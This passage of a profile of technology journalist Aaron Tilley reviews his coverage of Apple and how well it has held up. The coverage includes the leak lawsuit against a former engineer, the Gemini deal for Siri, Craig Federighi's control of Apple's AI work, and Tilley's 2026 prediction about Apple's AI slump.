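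Apple fired Aude in December 2023. It alleged that during an interview the month before, he had gone to the bathroom and deleted evidence from his phone, including the messaging app Signal. The allegations never went to trial. The court dismissed the case on 6 February 2025 after Apple and Aude reached an agreement, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Settles Lawsuit Against Former Employee Who Leaked to The Information* (2025). The terms are not public.

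Aude posted an apology on X the same day. He admitted sharing confidential information with journalists and called it "a profound and expensive mistake". This confirms that he leaked, but he named no journalist or article and did not address Apple's claims about deleted evidence or his motives. The apology was probably a condition of the settlement, as 9to5Mac's *Former iOS engineer sued by Apple issues apology as lawsuit is dismissed* suggested, so it is weak evidence of what he would have said freely.

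### Gruber's verdict on Tilley

The Journal laid off Tilley and other technology reporters and editors less than four weeks after the dismissal. Gruber wrote on Daring Fireball that the affair "couldn't have helped", though he admitted he had no idea whether the two events were connected. He argued that a newspaper would not like to see a source publicly regret having talked to its reporter. But Aude regretted leaking and the consequences for himself. He did not accuse any journalist of exposing him or of getting a story wrong, and much of Apple's evidence came from screenshots he had saved on his own work phone. The lawsuit also cannot explain why the Journal laid off the other reporters and editors.

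Gruber added that Tilley "wasn't very good at covering Apple". He gave no examples in that post, so the case for his judgment depends on what he had written elsewhere. His criticisms of the June 2024 article's originality and reasoning are fair, but they don't show that Tilley got the facts about Siri wrong, and Ma's earlier account supports those facts. The modem article is harder to reconcile with Gruber's judgment, because it explained in detail a failure that Apple had kept private. The day after dismissing Tilley's work, Gruber published a long essay criticizing Apple for promoting a new Siri that it could not deliver.

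## Covering Apple's AI strategy at The Information since 2025

Tilley returned to The Information in May 2025, two months after Apple postponed the improved Siri it had announced the year before. Fortune reported that spring that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had lost faith in the ability of John Giannandrea, the head of AI, to develop new products. Apple transferred Siri from Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset and now reported to the software chief, Craig Federighi.

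The new leaders had to decide which AI models Siri would use. Apple could use its own foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many products, or pay an outside supplier for a stronger one. It eventually chose Google's Gemini. Much of Tilley's reporting since his return concerns that choice and Apple's reluctance to spend as heavily on AI as its rivals.

| Date | Subject of report | Co-authors | Standing in December 2026 |
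|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Renting out servers with Apple chips | None named | Untested |
| August 2025 | Apple's aversion to large acquisitions | Ma, Pau | Weaker since Apple reportedly paid almost $2 billion for a start-up |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI's hiring of Apple hardware staff | Ma, Liu, Osawa | Apple's own lawsuit supports it |
| January 2026 | How Apple uses Gemini | Palazzolo, Efrati | Apple confirmed the supplier |
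| January 2026 | Federighi's control of AI strategy | Ma | Main plan carried out, private details unconfirmed |
| April 2026 | Coding course for Siri staff | Efrati | Unconfirmed |
| November 2026 | Larger, robotic HomeView | None named | Untested |

### Servers, acquisitions and hiring in 2025

In July 2025 Tilley reported that Apple had discussed renting out servers that ran on its own chips, in competition with Amazon's cloud business. He cited "three people involved in the effort", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple looked into building its own AWS competitor*. Executives believed that Apple's chips could run trained AI models more cheaply than the alternatives. The Siri team had tried the servers first, to turn text into speech, and Photos and Apple Music followed. Apple considered offering the service through staff who already worked with app developers, so it would not have needed to build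 a corporate sales force.

By the time Tilley described the plan, Michael Abbott, the executive who championed it, had left in 2023, and discussions had continued only into the first half of 2024. Tilley reported that the plan's current status was unclear, and it still is. At the Journal, Tilley and Yang had used the name "Project ACDC" for the design of a data center chip, while 9to5Mac uses it for the rental service. The chip and the service may be two parts of one project.

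In August, Tilley, Ma and Valida Pau reported in The Information that investment bankers had asked Apple that summer whether it wanted a major AI deal. Apple's answer so far was "not so much", they wrote, although it had made about seven small acquisitions that year. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, was the strongest advocate of a large AI purchase, according to MacRumors' *Apple Discussed Buying Mistral AI and Perplexity* (2025). He had earlier supported buying Netflix and Tesla, but Cook rejected both ideas. Federighi was among the executives reluctant to make a large AI purchase, because he thought Apple could build the technology itself.

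According to the headline, this aversion "could thwart" Apple's AI push. Tilley's colleague Peers disagreed the same day in *Why Tim Cook Is Right to Avoid Big Acquisitions*. Peers wrote that the talks about Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Mistral AI, a French model maker, had not moved forward, and hoped that Cook would refuse again.

Apple then became somewhat bolder, and by early February 2026 it had bought the Israeli start-up Q.ai for close to $2 billion, according to Financial Times sources cited by MacRumors. At that price it was Apple's second-largest acquisition, after the headphone maker Beats in 2014. The purchase doesn't make the August report wrong, since the three reporters had allowed for "few exceptions", but it is now worth mentioning when citing the report.

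The autumn report on OpenAI had the best sourcing of the three. According to The Information, Ma, Tilley, Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa relied on ten current and former Apple employees and a review of LinkedIn profiles. They found that OpenAI was recruiting from Apple's design, manufacturing and supply chain teams to build its own devices. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI is reportedly poaching Apple talent* puts the number of recruits at 25 or more. It adds that OpenAI had signed a manufacturing agreement with Luxshare for a product that suppliers likened to a smart speaker without a screen.

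Apple itself provided the strongest support for the 2025 report's account of OpenAI's hiring. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of a "systematic effort" to steal trade secrets and alleging that it had recruited more than 400 former Apple employees. In an article for The Information under his sole byline, Tilley reported that Apple had made counteroffers of more money and wider responsibilities as departures rose into the hundreds. Apple has a reason to make the problem look large, and its figure of 400 isn't limited to hardware staff, but Apple and the 2025 report agree that the hiring was happening. The deadline for the report's other main claim, that OpenAI would launch its first device in late 2026 or early 2027, has not yet passed.

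### Gemini and the new Siri

Tilley's archive has several items on the Google agreement, and not all deserve equal credit. The $1 billion price appears only in a brief at The Information. *Apple's AI Bet* (Dubach, 2025) links the same figure to a Bloomberg report of 5 November, so Bloomberg is the safer outlet to credit.

Stephanie Palazzolo, Amir Efrati and Tilley wrote the longer article, "How Apple is Using Gemini to Give ChatGPT-Like Answers", in January 2026, after Apple and Google had announced the agreement. The Information ran it under its AI Agenda heading. It is probably the source of a summary that MacRumors published the same week without naming a reporter. According to the summary, the new Siri would answer more factual questions conversationally and tell more stories. The summary also said these abilities could arrive as soon as spring, but they did not arrive by then.

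Another January brief on his author page reported that Apple might use Google's cloud and was discussing a deal for Google's Tensor Processing Units. This differed from Dubach's earlier description of a Gemini model running on Apple's own servers. According to MacRumors' *The Information Articles* (2026), The Information reported in March that Apple had asked Google to look into running Siri in Google's data centers, and in June that Siri would use Nvidia chips there. Both reports fit the brief's account of Apple using Google's cloud. The June report makes the Tensor deal look less important, although the brief had claimed only that the companies were discussing one.

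MacRumors does not name the reporters behind the March and June stories, or behind a July report that Apple wanted to buy AI chip companies, so these stories are not confirmed as Tilley's. The September report on AI servers is also unconfirmed, because Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple planning to sell AI servers powered by M8 Ultra chips*, does not name its reporter. Lovejoy writes that the plans were not final and that Apple did not expect to sell the servers before 2029.

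### Federighi and the Siri staff

Later in January, Tilley and Ma published a long report on how Federighi came to control Apple's AI work. Siegler confirms in *Apple's Twin Suns* that they wrote it, and MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026) summarizes it in detail.

In their account, Federighi had long distrusted AI because it was unpredictable. He preferred software whose behavior a designer could specify in advance, and he rejected a proposal to let AI rearrange the iPhone's home screen. He changed his mind about large language models when he tried them after ChatGPT's release. He later concluded that Apple's own models didn't perform well enough on its devices. The foundation models team thought this unfair, because Federighi's software group was responsible for adapting the models to run on a device. Some on the team also complained that nobody had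 told them clearly how Apple would use their work. Around the time Rockwell took over Siri, Federighi told his teams to consider building an outside company's model into it.

This seems to conflict with the August report, in which Federighi opposed buying AI companies because Apple could build its own technology. By then, according to the January report, his teams had been looking at outside models for several months at his direction. The two accounts can both be true, since renting a model costs less than buying a company and Apple still planned to develop smaller models for its devices. But someone who read only the August report would have thought Federighi more committed to Apple's own models than he was.

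Federighi's main plan was to use an outside model so that Apple could finally release the new Siri in 2026, and it worked. The account of his character is harder to verify. People who had worked closely with him called him highly cost-conscious, but some of the complaints came from a team with reason to resent him. Disagreement inside Apple seems to have continued. AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) described a new report of internal battles in November.

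On 15 April 2026 Tilley and Efrati reported that Apple was sending "a significant chunk" of its Siri programmers to a coding "bootcamp". The Siri group had hundreds of members, and Apple was about two months away from presenting its overhaul of Siri. The Information labels the story an exclusive and attributes it to people familiar with the team. Apple has not confirmed it. The timing could mean that the project was in trouble, or that the programmers had finished their main work on the release.

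Ten days earlier, Tilley had reported in The Information that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store had jumped 84 percent in a quarter, using figures from the research firm Sensor Tower. The number had fallen 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. The headline was phrased as a question about whether "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing it to an AI model, was the cause. That caution was appropriate, because a count of new apps cannot show how their developers made them.

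### The succession and the larger HomeView

Tilley also covered Apple's change of chief executive. In late 2025 his author page carried a brief reporting that John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, would probably succeed Cook. The order of items at The Information shows that Tilley's exclusive with Ma on the succession came after the brief. Apple announced on 20 April 2026 that Ternus would take over on 1 September. The brief was right about the successor, but like Tilley's other briefs, it is weak evidence that he had his own sources.

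His November report on the robotic HomeView compares the prototype's design to the iMac G4, an old Apple desktop computer. The report appeared the same day Apple promoted a new generation of home hardware in its quarterly results. Apple has not announced the robotic version.

### The prediction that Apple would reverse its AI slump

On 30 December 2025 Tilley published "2026 Predictions: Apple Will Reverse Its AI Slump". In the preview at The Information, he began by admitting that the publication had been among the critics of Apple's slowness in AI. He argued that Apple's caution about spending might turn out to be an advantage. Four months earlier, in an article he co-wrote, he had warned that its caution about deals could hold it back.

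The fullest account of his reasons is a summary by MacRumors, which credits only The Information. Investors were beginning to doubt that other companies' enormous spending on AI would pay off soon. Apple had spent much less, and held more than $130 billion in cash and securities that it could use to buy AI start-ups if they became cheaper. It could rent Gemini because large language models might become interchangeable and not worth the cost of building at the largest scale. Apple could also deliver AI features to iPhone owners through a software update, whereas an AI company that wanted its own device would first have to learn to manufacture and sell one. Siri also had new leaders and would get its overhaul in the spring.

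Apple did not launch the new Siri in the spring. In June, The Information said it would launch in September, and by 2 November Ternus was listing "the all-new Siri AI" among the products with which Apple was entering the holiday season (Apple, 2026). Siri therefore arrived within the year Tilley had named, but months later than he expected.

Apple's revenue for the fiscal year that ended on 26 September was a record $479 billion. Voorhees (2026) reported in *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* that iPhone revenue rose 17.5 percent in the final quarter to $57.6 billion, half of the company's total. Yet these figures are poor evidence for the prediction. If the new Siri came out in September, it was available for less than four weeks of the fiscal year. Tilley had also argued that Apple's failures in AI had not seriously hurt its main businesses. If he was right, strong iPhone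 sales were likely whether or not Siri improved.

The argument about spending has held up better. Tsai (2026), in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*, quotes a Guardian article in which an analyst credits Apple's "tepid approach" to AI infrastructure with protecting its cash flow while rivals faced doubts from investors. But Apple's research and development spending rose by $11.22 billion, or about 32 percent, to $45.77 billion, and its finance chief had said in April that investment in AI would come on top of existing plans. Apple doesn't report how much of the increase went to AI.

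Dubach, who mostly agreed with Tilley's argument, objected on the day it appeared that a sudden advance could make the existing models "look like toys". Models did improve greatly in 2026. Apple rents its strongest model from Google, so it can benefit from Google's progress without matching it, but it depends on a competitor in phones for that supply. *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, in which the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, reviews its own failed forecast, is more critical. The report had expected Apple's research to lead the way in personal AI, and concludes that Apple "ended up renting the frontier".

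The financial results don't show how well the new Siri works, because they include no figures for how many people use it or whether they are satisfied. The commentary on the results that Tsai collected doesn't mention Siri's quality either. If the slump was Apple's inability to release the assistant it had promised, it ended in 2026, as Tilley predicted, but if it was the weakness of Apple's own models, the Gemini agreement is a sign that it continued. Tilley's prediction was right about Apple's finances and too optimistic about the date, and it is too early to call it right about Siri.

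### His own statements on AI

Tilley does not appear to have given a personal view on AI safety, the risks of AI or its regulation in any post, interview or video appearance. His closest public statement to an opinion on AI is the December 2025 prediction, which concerns Apple's business strategy. His articles do not establish his own views either. The distrust of unpredictable software in the January 2026 report, for example, is Federighi's, and Tilley may not share it.
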